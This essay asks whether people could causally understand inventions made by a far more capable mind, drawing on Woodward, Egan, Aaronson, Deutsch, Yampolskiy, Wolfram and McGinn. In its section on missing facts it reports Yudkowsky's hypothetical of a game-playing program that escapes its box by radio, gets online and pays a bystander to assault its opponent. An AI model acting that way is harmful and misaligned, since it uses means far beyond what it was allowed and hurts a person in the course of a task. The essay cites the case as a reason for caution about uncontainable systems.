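# Can humans causally understand the inventions of a far more capable mind?

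## What it means to understand a device causally

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. If one existed, it would presumably give people inventions in the broad sense, including devices, drugs, programs, proofs, plans and trained neural networks. To understand an invention causally is to know what difference each part makes to what it does, and why, well enough to predict the effect of a change. People who must approve a new drug or decide whether to switch on a new AI system would like to know how it works first, but it isn't obvious that they could find out, or how long it would take them.

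The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, offered a homely example. People of the 11th century want to cool a house. They can follow a plan to fetch cool water from the river and run it over surfaces nearby. Now show them a sketch of an air conditioner, without running the machine and without explaining it. They will not recognise the sketch as a good solution, because they lack the facts that would let them see why it works. (An agent with options of this sort is, in Yudkowsky's term, strongly cognitively uncontainable.)

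A good deal hangs on the two conditions, that nobody runs the machine and nobody explains it. Give the same people a working air conditioner and a supply of electricity, and within the hour they will know that it cools a room. They still won't understand it, but they will have something, and it helps to separate what they might have:

- using the machine, which takes a switch and a hot day;
- predicting it, for instance knowing that the room will cool more slowly in the afternoon heat;
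- tracing it, that is, finding which part makes which difference by changing or blocking parts and watching the effect;
- explaining why this arrangement of parts cools a room when most arrangements would not;
- redesigning it, which means changing the machine on purpose and being right beforehand about the result.

These abilities run roughly from easy to hard, though not strictly, since a tinkerer can sometimes improve a machine by luck. Causal understanding requires both tracing and explaining, and a successful redesign is perhaps the best evidence that someone can do both.

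### Watching and intervening

Watching a machine closely may not reveal what causes what, because two things can vary together without either causing the other. A barometer's reading and a storm both depend on atmospheric pressure, so seeing the needle drop is a good reason to expect a storm, but pushing it down with a finger is not. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this difference with a "do" operator, which marks a value that somebody has set rather than merely observed. In that notation, P(storm | reading = low) differs from P(storm), while P(storm | do(reading = low)) equals P(storm).

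According to the philosopher James Woodward, C causes E, roughly, if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is a "surgical" change, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions for one. The intervention alone must fix the value of C. It must not affect E by a route that bypasses C. Nothing that separately affects E may cause the intervention. Other causes of E, except those on the path through C, must keep their values. A drug trial without a placebo group can easily break the second condition, since patients who swallow a pill may recover because they expect to, even if the drug does nothing.

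Observation can fail even when it is perfect. Take an example from the same encyclopedia entry and dress it as an air conditioner. Let X be the speed of the machine's compressor, Y the temperature of its outdoor coil, and Z the amount of cooling indoors. Suppose that

Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V,

where a, b and c are fixed numbers, and U and V gather up every other influence. Substituting the equation for Y into the equation for Z gives

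Z = dX + W, with d = b + ac and W = cU + V.

Suppose two theories of the machine share the equation for Y, but one uses the original equation for Z and the other uses the rewritten one. Both imply the same correlations among speed, coil temperature and cooling, so observation alone can't distinguish them. But the outdoor coil has its own effect on the cooling only under the original equation. To find out which theory is right, someone has to force the coil to a chosen temperature, whatever the compressor is doing.

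In Woodward's account, a causal explanation is meant to answer what he calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with the electric field around a long charged wire. Coulomb's law gives the field's strength from the wire's shape and charge, and it also gives the field if someone bends the wire into a loop or flattens it into a plane. The explanation leaves out the wire's colour because repainting the wire wouldn't change the field. Explanations differ in how many of these what-if questions they can answer. Hooke's law, which makes a spring's pull proportional to its stretch, fails once someone stretches the spring too far, whereas Newton's law of gravitation holds under a much wider range of changes.

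### Three interventions on an air conditioner

A domestic air conditioner pumps a fluid, the refrigerant, round a closed loop. The loop runs through a coil of tubing indoors, a compressor, another coil outdoors and a narrow valve. Suppose the 11th-century investigators have a running machine, as much time as they like, and no theory.

Suppose people studying an air conditioner stop its compressor but leave the fans running. If they cut power to the whole machine, the fans would stop too, and they couldn't tell which loss mattered. With only the compressor off, the air soon leaves the indoor coil as warm as it arrived, so the draught alone doesn't cool the room.

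Next they restart the machine and wrap the outdoor coil in blankets. The coil gets hotter, the compressor works harder, and the cooling indoors weakens. This should surprise anyone who thinks the machine simply makes cold indoors and blows it into the room, because it shows that the cooling depends on something outside. Wrapping the coil is a crude way of forcing its temperature, and it also decides between the two sets of equations.

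Finally they let the refrigerant out. The cooling fails although the compressor goes on turning, at least for a while. (In many machines the returning refrigerant also cools the compressor's motor, so they should take their readings before it overheats.)

Engineers run experiments much like these. In *Performance of a Residential Heat Pump Operating in the Cooling Mode*, Kim, Payne and colleagues (2006) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested a home unit first without faults and then with single faults they had introduced deliberately. The unit's self-adjusting valve made the faults harder to detect than a simple fixed opening would have. Someone tracing an unfamiliar machine could likewise miss an important part, because disturbing it may have little effect if another part compensates. In a journal paper of the same title, Payne, Domanski and colleagues (2006) turned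 the test data into a rule-based chart that a technician could use to detect and diagnose faults without knowing any thermodynamics.

The 11th-century investigators could draw a chart too. They would know that the cooling depends on the compressor, the outdoor coil and the fluid, and they could probably maintain the machine for years. But they could not explain why circulating a fluid carries heat out of a cool room and into hotter air, when heat by itself flows the other way.

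A liquid takes up heat as it boils, and it boils at a lower temperature when the pressure is lower. The valve lets refrigerant into the indoor coil at low pressure, so it boils below room temperature and draws heat from the room's air. The compressor then squeezes the vapour until it will condense at a temperature above that of the outdoor air. In the outdoor coil, the vapour turns back into liquid and gives up the heat.

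None of the three interventions tests this principle. Investigators could test it by putting some refrigerant in a strong vessel, changing the pressure, and noting when it boils. But they would first have to think of pressure as a quantity they can set and measure, and nothing in the list of the machine's parts suggests that. This seems to be the real difficulty, because people can use interventions only to study variables they have already thought of.

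Understanding the principle makes it possible to redesign the device. Anyone who knows why the indoor coil is cold and the outdoor coil hot can see that swapping their roles would warm the house. The heat pump that Kim and colleagues tested can make this swap, since it is in effect an air conditioner that can also run the loop in reverse.

### Mechanisms, and how much detail they need

Interventions yield a diagram of arrows from causes to effects. Philosophers of biology have asked what must connect each cause to its effect. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. The entities in an air conditioner are the coils, the valve and the refrigerant, and the activities are boiling, squeezing and condensing. A full description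 has no gaps between start and finish. If nobody can name the activity that leads from one stage to the next, the description is a "mechanism sketch" with black boxes in it. The blanket-and-leak experiments would give people in the 11th century only a sketch of the air conditioner.

Machamer and colleagues also point out that an explanation can make perfect sense and be false. Feeling that we understand a strange invention is therefore weak evidence that our explanation of it is right. In 1954, for example, James Watson proposed that amino acids line up to form a protein by dropping into holes along a strand of RNA, with the neighbouring bases fixing the shape of each hole. The mechanism was clear and fitted the evidence of the time. Biologists then found that most of the RNA in cells was similar across species, although the DNA varied widely. Holes so similar could hardly sort amino acids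 into such different proteins.

Understanding a device also depends on what people accept as an explanation. In every field, explanations end at entities and activities that people in the field accept without further explanation, and these change over time. Seventeenth-century natural philosophers wanted explanations in terms of pushing, turning and colliding. Electrical attraction, chemical attraction and energy were accepted later. Pushing alone can't explain an air conditioner, so someone who accepts only pushing will never find an explanation that satisfies them.

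Philosophers disagree about how complete a causal description must be, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports both sides. Carl Craver holds that the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse was only a sketch, because it included channels opening and closing in the cell membrane without specifying the molecules responsible. Critics answer that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, or at least not harm it. Michael Strevens proposes a way to decide what to leave out. To explain why a window broke, for example, he removes every fact that affected only how it broke and keeps those that made a difference to whether it broke.

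The dispute over how much detail causal understanding requires matters little for a thermostat but a lot for an invention with billions of parts. If understanding requires every relevant detail, then almost by definition nobody will understand such an invention. If it requires only the facts that make a difference to the behaviour in question, a short explanation may exist, though this has to be checked case by case. The looser standard seems better for this purpose, because people want causal understanding so that they know what a change would do, and most details don't help with that.

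### Aspirin

People can use an invention long before they can explain how it works. A randomised trial can establish that a drug brings about recovery without revealing its mechanism, and aspirin's mechanism remained unknown for most of a century. *From plant extract to molecular panacea* recounts Edward Stone's 1763 report that willow bark, aspirin's precursor, relieved fevers. According to the review *Novel Applications of NSAIDs*, Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at Bayer, prepared a pure sample of acetylsalicylic acid in August 1897, and Bayer began selling it as Aspirin in 1899.

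Doctors and households then used aspirin for seventy-two years because of its observed effects. The pharmacologist John Vane later wrote, in Vane and Botting (2003), that little was known about the real mechanism before 1971. Researchers knew mostly how aspirin differed from other drugs. Its effect on inflammation was different from that of steroids, and it dulled pain in a different way from opiates.

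*Inhibition of prostaglandin synthesis as a mechanism of action for aspirin-like drugs* (Vane, 1971) identified aspirin's main mechanism. Aspirin blocks the body's production of prostaglandins from a fatty acid, which accounts for its effects on pain, fever and inflammation. *Variability in the Responsiveness to Low-Dose Aspirin* describes how Philip Majerus and collaborators explained this at the molecular level in the mid-1970s, using proteins from human platelets and aspirin radioactively labelled on its acetyl group. Aspirin attaches that group to the enzyme cyclooxygenase, which platelets need to make a clotting signal, so the same chemistry also explains why aspirin hinders clotting.

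Chemists had known the structure of aspirin, a molecule of 21 atoms, since the 19th century, but how it works was hard to explain because the body it acts on is complicated. Any simple invention may be hard to explain if it works through something complicated, and a superintelligence that designed drugs, or plans for an economy, would be making inventions of this kind. Researchers eventually explained aspirin by working out the chemistry of the prostaglandins, but this does not prove that every such invention will be explained.

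### The inventor and the invention

People might be unable to understand a superintelligence but still be able to understand what it makes. Nobody who plays worse chess than the program Deep Blue can predict exactly where it will move because, as Yudkowsky points out, anyone who could do that could play at least as well by making the predicted moves. But once Deep Blue has moved, anyone can study the move. People can also study a finished invention, which they can stop, open, and copy, and they can break the copies one part at a time.

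A surprising invention does not need a superior inventor either. A program that is less capable than humans overall can still surprise them by searching among designs they find hard to think about. A superintelligence, if asked for a better mousetrap, might produce an unsurprising design with a spring and a lever.

Understanding a device is harder to separate from predicting a mind when the device is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical weights set by training rather than chosen by a programmer. If a superintelligence hands over another AI system, the invention is also an agent, and understanding it partly means predicting a mind. The two problems are still not quite the same, because people can freeze a network, run it again on the same input, and change a single weight while holding all the others fixed. That is a cleaner intervention than anyone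 can perform on an air conditioner.

Ted Chiang's *Catching crumbs from the table* (2000), a one-page science-fiction story in *Nature*, imagines humans trying to understand the inventions of far more capable minds. Enhanced "metahumans" have taken over research and share their findings by "digital neural transfer", which ordinary people cannot receive. Human scientists now try to interpret metahuman work. Some decipher poor translations of metahuman papers. Others take apart metahuman devices to learn the physical principles behind them, not to make rival products, and the narrator reports that analysing the devices' crystal structure often yields new insights. Still others study a metahuman laboratory from a distance with a portable neutrino detector, itself a metahuman device that no human has explained. The story is fiction, not evidence, but its scientists are in the position that a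 superintelligence would create, and it leaves open how far their work could get.

There are three main views on whether humans can causally understand the inventions of a far more capable mind. One holds that humans can understand anything that any mind can, given enough time and external memory. Another holds that some inventions are beyond human understanding because explaining them would require concepts that human minds cannot form. A third holds that people could understand these inventions, but only through a very long process of tracing causes part by part, as neuroscientists do when they map the circuits of a brain.

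## The view that patience and notes are enough

The science-fiction writer Greg Egan argued for the universality claim, the view that time and external memory are enough, in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). He said that his 1988 Amiga 500 could do anything his 2008 iMac could do, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspected that something broadly similar was true of minds. Billion-year-old aliens might think faster than people and have more facts available, but they would use the same general-purpose tools of thought. So with enough patience, "and a very large notebook", people could understand whatever the aliens had to say.

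The one exception Egan made was that the Amiga couldn't keep up with outside events in real time. This matters little for a drug or a proof, which people can study at their own pace, but it matters more for an invention that acts on its own, such as a program that trades shares thousands of times a second. People might come to understand each trade perfectly, but only years after it went through.

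### A ceiling on computing power

Egan was drawing on a notion from computer science. A computer is Turing complete if it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. This takes surprisingly little. The machine has to read a symbol, write another in its place, move to a neighbouring symbol, and choose its next step from a fixed table of rules. But it also needs somewhere to write. A finite automaton, a machine whose only memory is a fixed number of internal states, can't check whether the brackets match in a formula of any length, because a long enough formula has more open brackets than the machine has states to count them with. With a notebook, the same machine could count without limit. (A brain on its own has a finite memory too, so Egan's argument needs the notebook as much as the patience.)

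The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the same idea in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He accepted that superintelligent machines were possible, but not that they would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. He drew an analogy with computers. Above a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, though at different speeds, so we shouldn't expect some machines to be as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond finite automata. (Mathematicians can define stronger machines, but nobody knows how to build one.) If future minds merely thought ten thousand times faster than ours, people could still understand the history those minds made by playing it "in extreme slow motion".

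A human would need to think for 10,000 days without sleep, or about 27 years, to match one day of thought by such a mind. At 2,000 working hours a year, it would take 120 years. In a comment under the post, Aaronson allowed that future creatures might run a million times faster than he does. Matching one day of their thought would take a sleepless human about 2,700 years.

### Universal explainers

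In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can reach any explanation that any other entity can reach. This is a separate claim from Turing completeness, because a new laptop is Turing complete but can't produce explanations until somebody installs the right program. Deutsch defended the idea in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, where he discussed hardware and software in turn.

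On hardware, Deutsch argues that brains are Turing complete, so other minds can outdo them only in speed and memory, and people can add both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. This goes further than Egan, whose argument required only a notebook. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that aliens may grasp things our brains aren't adapted to grasp. That would be a case of cognitive closure, in which a mind cannot form the concepts a given explanation needs. Deutsch answers that any specialised part of a brain is itself a computer, joined to the rest by electrical and chemical signals, so an artificial device that computed the same signals would do the same job.

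Deutsch thinks that people run software for creating explanations and that other animals don't. A wolf chasing a rabbit can dodge trees it has never seen before, but the knowledge is in its genes, and another wolf would do the same in the same circumstances. People can tell a story about the wolf, which Deutsch regards as the same kind of activity as forming an explanation. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human intellect if someone altered it neuron by neuron, though he thinks the project would be highly immoral. So apes could have nearly the same computing ability as humans and still be far worse at creating explanations.

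Deutsch told Patel that no experiment could refute his view that the human program has no limits, but that anyone who declares something beyond explanation has to explain why. Mathematicians have done so for undecidable propositions by proving that they exist. Even if the laws of physics contained an undecidable function, he says, it would limit only what people could predict, and they could still write the function down and understand its properties.

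Put together, these arguments come to something like this:

1. Past a modest threshold, any computer can run any program, given enough time and memory.
2. A person with a pen and unlimited paper is past that threshold.
3. A superintelligence is a physical system, and a computer could in principle run its thinking as a program.
4. So a person with enough time and paper could carry out every step of a superintelligence's thinking.
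5. Whoever can carry out the thinking by which a mind understands something can understand it too.
6. So a person with enough time and paper could understand whatever a superintelligence understands, including its inventions.

The argument is fairly secure up to the conclusion that a person could carry out every step. Its weak point is the premise that carrying out the steps is enough for understanding. Deutsch doesn't need that premise in quite that form, because he claims directly that people already have the explaining program.

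### Following the steps without understanding them

Suppose a clerk follows a table of rules to turn a page of numbers into another page of numbers, then another, for thousands of pages. Nobody has told her that the numbers are pressures and temperatures inside an air conditioner, or that the last one is the temperature of a room. She has simulated the machine correctly without knowing that it cools anything. The philosopher John Searle made the same point about language with his Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions.

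One reply is that the clerk and her paper together understand the machine, even if she alone doesn't. That may be true, but it doesn't help her much. She can answer a what-if question correctly by changing a number on the first page and reworking all the other pages, but she can't predict the answer before she finishes, and the next question will take just as many pages.

A better reply is that Egan's humans learn from aliens by listening and taking notes, as students do, rather than by simulating the aliens' brains. A reader commenting on *Interview with Greg Egan* as "D" observed that Einstein explained all his ideas to other people, and that an alien only moderately smarter than Einstein could presumably explain its ideas to him. Another reader cited the philosopher Donald Davidson's attack on conceptual schemes, taking it to imply that anything that thinks can be translated, given enough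 time.

I don't think Turing completeness does much to support this version of the argument. D doubted its importance too, and pointed out that the chess programs Chessmaster and Rybka run on the same hardware, yet Rybka is about 400 rating points stronger, enough to expect about ten of every eleven points. A third reader noted that earthworms have neurons and sensors too. And if someone trained a chimpanzee to follow the rules of a simple Turing machine, the argument from computing would imply that chimpanzees can understand quantum mechanics, given enough paper. Egan can avoid this result because he limits his claim to beings that have "mastered abstract reasoning". But the claim that human abstract reasoning is enough to learn anything is a conjecture about minds, and no theorem about computers settles it.

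### Small memories and short lives

Understanding may also require holding many things in mind at once, and a person with a billion facts in a notebook can still think about only a few of them at a time. Harald Striepe, another of the interview's readers, argued that people need enough working memory to grasp a complex relationship, and that this differs from carrying out a single stream of tasks.

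People get round this by grouping parts. The word "compressor" stands for a motor, a shaft, a seal and many smaller parts, and someone who has learned what a compressor does can stop thinking about them. The loop of an air conditioner then has five things in it, counting the refrigerant, and is easy to keep in mind.

Grouping works when most parts hardly affect one another. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and a thousand parts form 499,500. In an air conditioner, nearly all of these pairs can be ignored, since the shape of a screw in the casing hardly affects the valve. Human engineers design machines this way partly because they would otherwise lose track of how the parts interact. A designer with a far larger working memory would have less reason to, and might hand over a device in which thousands of parts affect one another and no short summary of any group is accurate.

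Lifespan is the other limit. Nobody has 120 working years, so one person must pass the notes on to the next. This helps only if learning a result takes much less time than finding it. Suppose a career lasts 80,000 hours, and a newcomer can learn in one hour what took earlier scholars ten hours to work out. The first scholar does 80,000 hours of work. The second spends 8,000 hours catching up and adds 72,000. Each successor has more to learn and adds less, and the total never passes 800,000 hours, because by then catching up would take a whole career. A mind 10,000 times faster would do the same work in 80 hours, or a little over three days.

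I made up these figures, but any fixed ratio of learning time to discovery time gives a similar ceiling. To get past it, people have to find shorter ways of teaching old results, or divide the subject so that nobody has to learn all of it.

Understanding of a modern microprocessor is divided among many people, because it has billions of transistors and no single engineer understands the whole of it. Four transistors can make a gate whose output is off only when both of its inputs are on. The people who design the adding circuit rely on that rule without thinking about the transistors. The people who design the processor rely on the adder in the same way, and most programmers think about neither. For any given part, there is usually an engineer who can say what would happen if it were changed, though not the same engineer for every part. The engineers therefore have causal understanding of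 the chip as a group, and I see no good reason to require that one person have all of it.

A group's understanding can still fail where one specialty meets another. For example, processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early, then discarding the results if the guess was wrong. Designers long treated the discarded work as harmless. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that exploits the traces this work leaves in the chip's fast memory. A hostile program can work out other programs' secrets by timing its own access to that memory. One engineer could have known the guessing circuits thoroughly and another could have known the memory just as well, without either noticing the problem.

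The chip's engineers also chose how to divide it, so that each piece would suit a human team. People studying a superintelligence's invention might lack that advantage. The example is therefore good evidence that people can divide the work of understanding something too large for any one of them, but weaker evidence that they could do so for a device they didn't design.

### Differences between people

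Patel pressed Deutsch on humans who don't seem to be universal explainers. By his account, the US National Adult Literacy Survey found that 21 to 24 per cent of Americans were at the lowest level and couldn't do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could if they came to want the education enough, except for people with something like brain damage. When the share is that large, he thinks the cause must be software, meaning roughly what people have learned and what they want to learn. When some of his own relatives were forced to migrate, they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

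Patel said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different adoptive families correlate at about 0.8, about as closely as the scores of people who take the test on two different days. Deutsch replied that adults might be responding to some trait that nobody has identified, and treating both twins alike at the age of three or four because of it. Patel found this hard to believe, because parents in different households, and often in different countries, would have to respond reliably and unknowingly to a trait that researchers had missed.

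Patel makes the stronger case in this exchange, because Deutsch offered a possibility without evidence. But twin studies measure how people score now, not what anyone could learn with unlimited time, so they can't refute Deutsch. In any case, humanity could understand an invention even if only a few people ever managed it.

Human brains are all built on much the same plan, yet some people easily learn what others never master in practice. This suggests that the gap between humans and a mind built on another plan could be much wider.

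Aaronson later described superintelligence in these terms. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022), he defended the concept against the psychologist Steven Pinker, who compared it to Superman's powers. Aaronson meant something that would exceed the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person, not "mere memory or calculation speed". He saw no reason to think the human brain was near the physical limit, because the width of the birth canal and the supply of energy had constrained it, and evolution had not optimised it for algebraic number theory.

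A mind like that could still be a Turing machine, so Aaronson's two positions are compatible. But slowing a mind down helps us follow it much less when it has better insight than when it is only faster. If a chess grandmaster thought aloud at a hundredth of her usual pace, a beginner still might not see why she dismissed a move at a glance.

In his 2008 post, Aaronson also predicted that human-level AI would probably take many more centuries or millennia. In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), he admitted the error and blamed it on having placed the burden of proof only on those who predicted dramatic change. By 2025, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about the book of that name by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he wanted governments to be more cautious about AI, though he was less confident of doom than Yudkowsky and Soares were. In August 2026, in *Enough with all the world-historic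 milestones*, he called 2026 "pretty clearly the last year" of mathematical research in the style he had known.

The ceiling on computing power doesn't depend on when AI arrives, so the failed forecast isn't evidence against it. But Aaronson's explanation of his mistake seems to apply to Deutsch, who places the burden of proof only on those who believe in limits to understanding. The lack of a good argument for a limit is a rather weak reason to conclude that none exists.

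### Possibility and cost

The objections do not refute the universality claim as a claim about what is possible. If a superintelligence understands an invention, some group of people with enough time, paper and tools could perhaps understand it too, provided that human minds can form the ideas it requires. The claim does not establish how long they would need.

Deutsch grants that speed matters, and his example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. With 30 cities there are about 4.4 × 10³⁰ possible trips, and a computer checking a billion of them every second would take roughly 10,000 times the age of the universe. A good modern algorithm can find the shortest trip in under a second on a laptop. The same laptop can run either method, so we can't tell from its being Turing complete which one its owner will think of. Some processes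 may have no quick method at all, a property called computational irreducibility. Where a quick method does exist, people still have to find it, and a superintelligence would presumably be far better at that.

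## The view that some inventions lie beyond human minds

People might never understand a superintelligence's inventions for at least four reasons. They might lack facts that an invention relies on. The invention might be too big to hold in mind, it might have no short explanation, or it might need concepts that no human can form. Writers often conflate these reasons, even though a good teacher could supply the missing facts and perhaps nobody could supply the missing concepts.

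### Missing facts

An agent is cognitively uncontainable, in Yudkowsky's sense, if people can't hold all of its possible strategies in mind. A beginner can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, though he knows it won't tip the board over. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, anyone who knows the basic strategy can force a draw even against a perfect player. Yudkowsky used the air conditioner to illustrate strong uncontainability, in which the agent also knows facts that people don't.

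A single unknown fact can make many strategies possible. Yudkowsky imagines a noughts-and-crosses program that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. Knowing everything about noughts and crosses wouldn't help the opponent foresee this. An invention could likewise rely on a reaction that no chemist has seen, so the best chemists in the world might study the blueprint and conclude that the invention does nothing.

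This is a good reason not to switch on a strange machine merely because it looks harmless. But the missing facts aren't permanently out of reach. The inventor might tell people, and if it doesn't, they can experiment. Any fact the machine relies on must affect what it does, so someone who changes the right part under the right conditions will see a difference, though finding those conditions could take centuries.

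### The student and the mouse

A slow learner and a creature that can't learn may look alike at first. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with three observers of a system that keeps designing new aircraft. A mouse might find every design new, but it can't learn the principles behind them. A student of aerospace engineering finds the designs new and can learn from them. A superintelligent alien would understand all the designs but might find none of them new.

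Their definition of learnability concerns a series of artefacts and someone observing it. Having seen everything up to time t, the observer predicts the artefact that will appear at some later time T, and ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is. The series is learnable for that observer if a longer history always lowers the expected error. In symbols, whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)],

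where E is the average over any randomness in the artefacts. Suppose that after ten designs the student's guess at the wingspan of the fiftieth is wrong by six metres on average, and after twenty designs by four. The series is learnable for her if her error keeps falling in this way for every later design. The mouse does no better after a thousand designs than after ten.

Hughes and colleagues also define novelty. However far ahead the observer looks, some still later artefact must be harder to predict from what she knows now. For every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that

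E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Hughes and colleagues argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence would have to produce artefacts that are both novel and learnable to a human observer. A television showing random static is learnable but not novel, since a viewer soon knows all there is to know about it. If someone keeps switching the set to an arbitrary new kind of static, what she sees is always novel but not learnable, because the earlier channels don't help her predict the next one.

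Learnability is weaker than causal understanding. The student might learn that wingspans keep growing, and predict them well, without knowing why they grow. Learnability is also too strict, because it requires every additional artefact to improve the student's predictions. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram writes in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025) that people typically spend months or years getting used to particular cases of the more abstract parts of his programming language, and then grasp the general idea rather quickly. Their errors might not fall at all during those months, so a long stretch without progress can't show that someone is incapable of learning.

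Hughes and colleagues imagine a person who reads Wikipedia articles in order of difficulty. She learns steadily until her memory is full, then begins to forget the earlier articles. Once she has forgotten what a derivative is, the article on the chain rule in calculus becomes harder, and reading more no longer lowers her error.

### Too much to hold in mind

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that superintelligent systems will make some decisions for which no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation. Part of his case is an earlier argument of his that uses the pigeonhole principle. If there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and some possible minds have far more, so no human could have a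 separate state of mind for each of theirs.

Suppose one mind is made of three on-off switches and another is made of four. The smaller mind has 8 possible states and the larger has 16. With only 8 states to represent 16, the smaller mind must use the same state for at least two of the larger mind's states, so it can't tell those two apart.

Yampolskiy makes a similar argument about explanations, which he compares to lossless file compression. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can shorten every string and still let people recover the original. Any such method can shorten fewer than one string in 500 by ten digits or more. If a decision depends on data and a model that can't be compressed, a complete account of the decision is as long as the data and the model.

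The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to storing every detail, which people rarely need to do. A combination lock with forty wheels has 10⁴⁰ settings, but anyone who understands one wheel understands the lock. A litre of air contains about 25 sextillion molecules, yet its pressure follows a simple law when someone heats it. The pigeonhole argument also counts only the brain's own states, but a person with unlimited paper has unlimited states to use. And only strings without a pattern can't be compressed. A working machine could have patternless regions, but it is unlikely to be entirely patternless, because most random arrangements of parts do nothing useful.

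Yampolskiy's bank example is more convincing. An AI refuses someone a mortgage based on a hundred facts about them. If it lists every fact and every weight in its network, the applicant learns nothing. If it mentions only the two most important facts, the explanation is inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed.

In a made-up example, the two most important facts about a loan applicant each count 3 points in her favour, and each of the other 98 counts 0.1 against her. Her total is 6 − 9.8 = −3.8, so the bank refuses the loan. Anyone who knew only the two main facts would expect the bank to approve it. But a short explanation can still account for the refusal, because many small marks against her outweighed two large ones in her favour. Such a summary works here because the points add up. If each fact changed the weight of all the others, no such summary might exist.

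Yampolskiy also notes that people could convert a neural network into an enormous tree of "if" statements, which they could read but not understand. He would rate an algorithm by the minimum intelligence needed to understand it, which seems sensible. He also predicts that people would be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ is a poor measure for this purpose, since it ranks people against each other rather than measuring how hard a concept is.

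Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes Yudkowsky on two meanings of "impossible". It can mean that somebody has proved a thing impossible from stated axioms, or only "I can't see any way to do that". Understanding a superintelligence's inventions is impossible, at most, in the second sense, whereas compressing every string is impossible in the first.

### No short explanation

A small example shows how a process can be computationally irreducible, with no shortcut to its result. The process starts with a row of squares, one black and the rest white, and makes each new row from the row above. The colour of each new square depends on the square directly above it and that square's two neighbours. If the left-hand neighbour is white, the new square is black when at least one of the other two is black. If the left-hand neighbour is black, the new square is black only when the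 other two are both white.

The numbers of black squares in the first seven rows are 1, 3, 3, 6, 4, 9 and 5. There's no obvious way to get the millionth number without working out the rows before it. Wolfram assumed that simple rules would lead to simple behaviour until he studied programs like this.

Suppose a superintelligence handed over a machine that worked like this. Irreducibility would prevent people from predicting its result quickly, but they could still trace every cause in it, perhaps very slowly. They could explain why a particular square was black by pointing to the three squares above it. To find out what would have happened had one of those three been white, they could change it and redo the rows below.

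The slowness of a full simulation would matter most for an invention that people can't try out beforehand. For example, they can't test a fifty-year plan for the world economy before adopting it. If the plan's effects were irreducible, the only way to learn them without carrying out the plan would be to simulate it in full detail, which might take longer than fifty years.

If a process is irreducible, a superintelligence has no shortcut through it either, so it doesn't have an explanation that people are missing. It may have found its invention by trying millions of designs and keeping one that worked. Some chess positions seem to be like this, since endgame tables list winning moves without any short reason why they win.

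Wolfram does think bigger brains would have an advantage, but for a different reason. He holds that every irreducible process contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", places where some regularity lets an observer skip steps. An easy example in the coloured squares is that changing a square can affect only the squares within one place of it in the next row, two places in the row after that, and so on. So anyone can tell at once that the change won't reach a square fifty places away within ten rows.

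Wolfram sees concepts as names for such pockets, and thinks science progresses by finding more of them. A human language has perhaps 30,000 common words, while today's neural networks can contain millions of what he calls emergent concepts, most of which have no name. A bigger brain could hold more concepts in mind at once and connect distant fields that no single human has time to learn. Wolfram compares a person listening to such a brain with a dog that hears a philosophical conversation and recognizes only the occasional "sit" or "fetch". He also expects that the bigger brain could give people a rough explanation, like one for a five-year-old.

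Whether people could get beyond the rough version depends on why they lacked the concept. In Wolfram's view, education is enough when a person only needs to learn where a pocket is, but finding a way through a whole network of pockets may take more brain capacity. He suspects that reaching higher abstractions requires a mixture of both, but he hasn't measured how much of each. Parts of his own programming language came to seem familiar because new ideas were developed and taught over four decades, without any change in anyone's brain.

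### Missing concepts

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), introduced cognitive closure as a limit on what a particular type of mind can grasp. A monkey may be able to grasp properties that a rat can't, and a human may be able to grasp properties that a monkey can't. It would be odd if no properties were closed to humans. Such properties can still be real and ordinary, as electrons are even though monkeys can't think about them.

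McGinn describes an imaginary mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives, as David Hume thought human minds did. It could never form the idea of an atom, so it could never explain anything that depends on atoms. But it could still notice that ice melts and wonder why. The worry about inventions is that people might likewise watch a machine work, ask sensible questions about it, and never be able to form the idea that would answer them.

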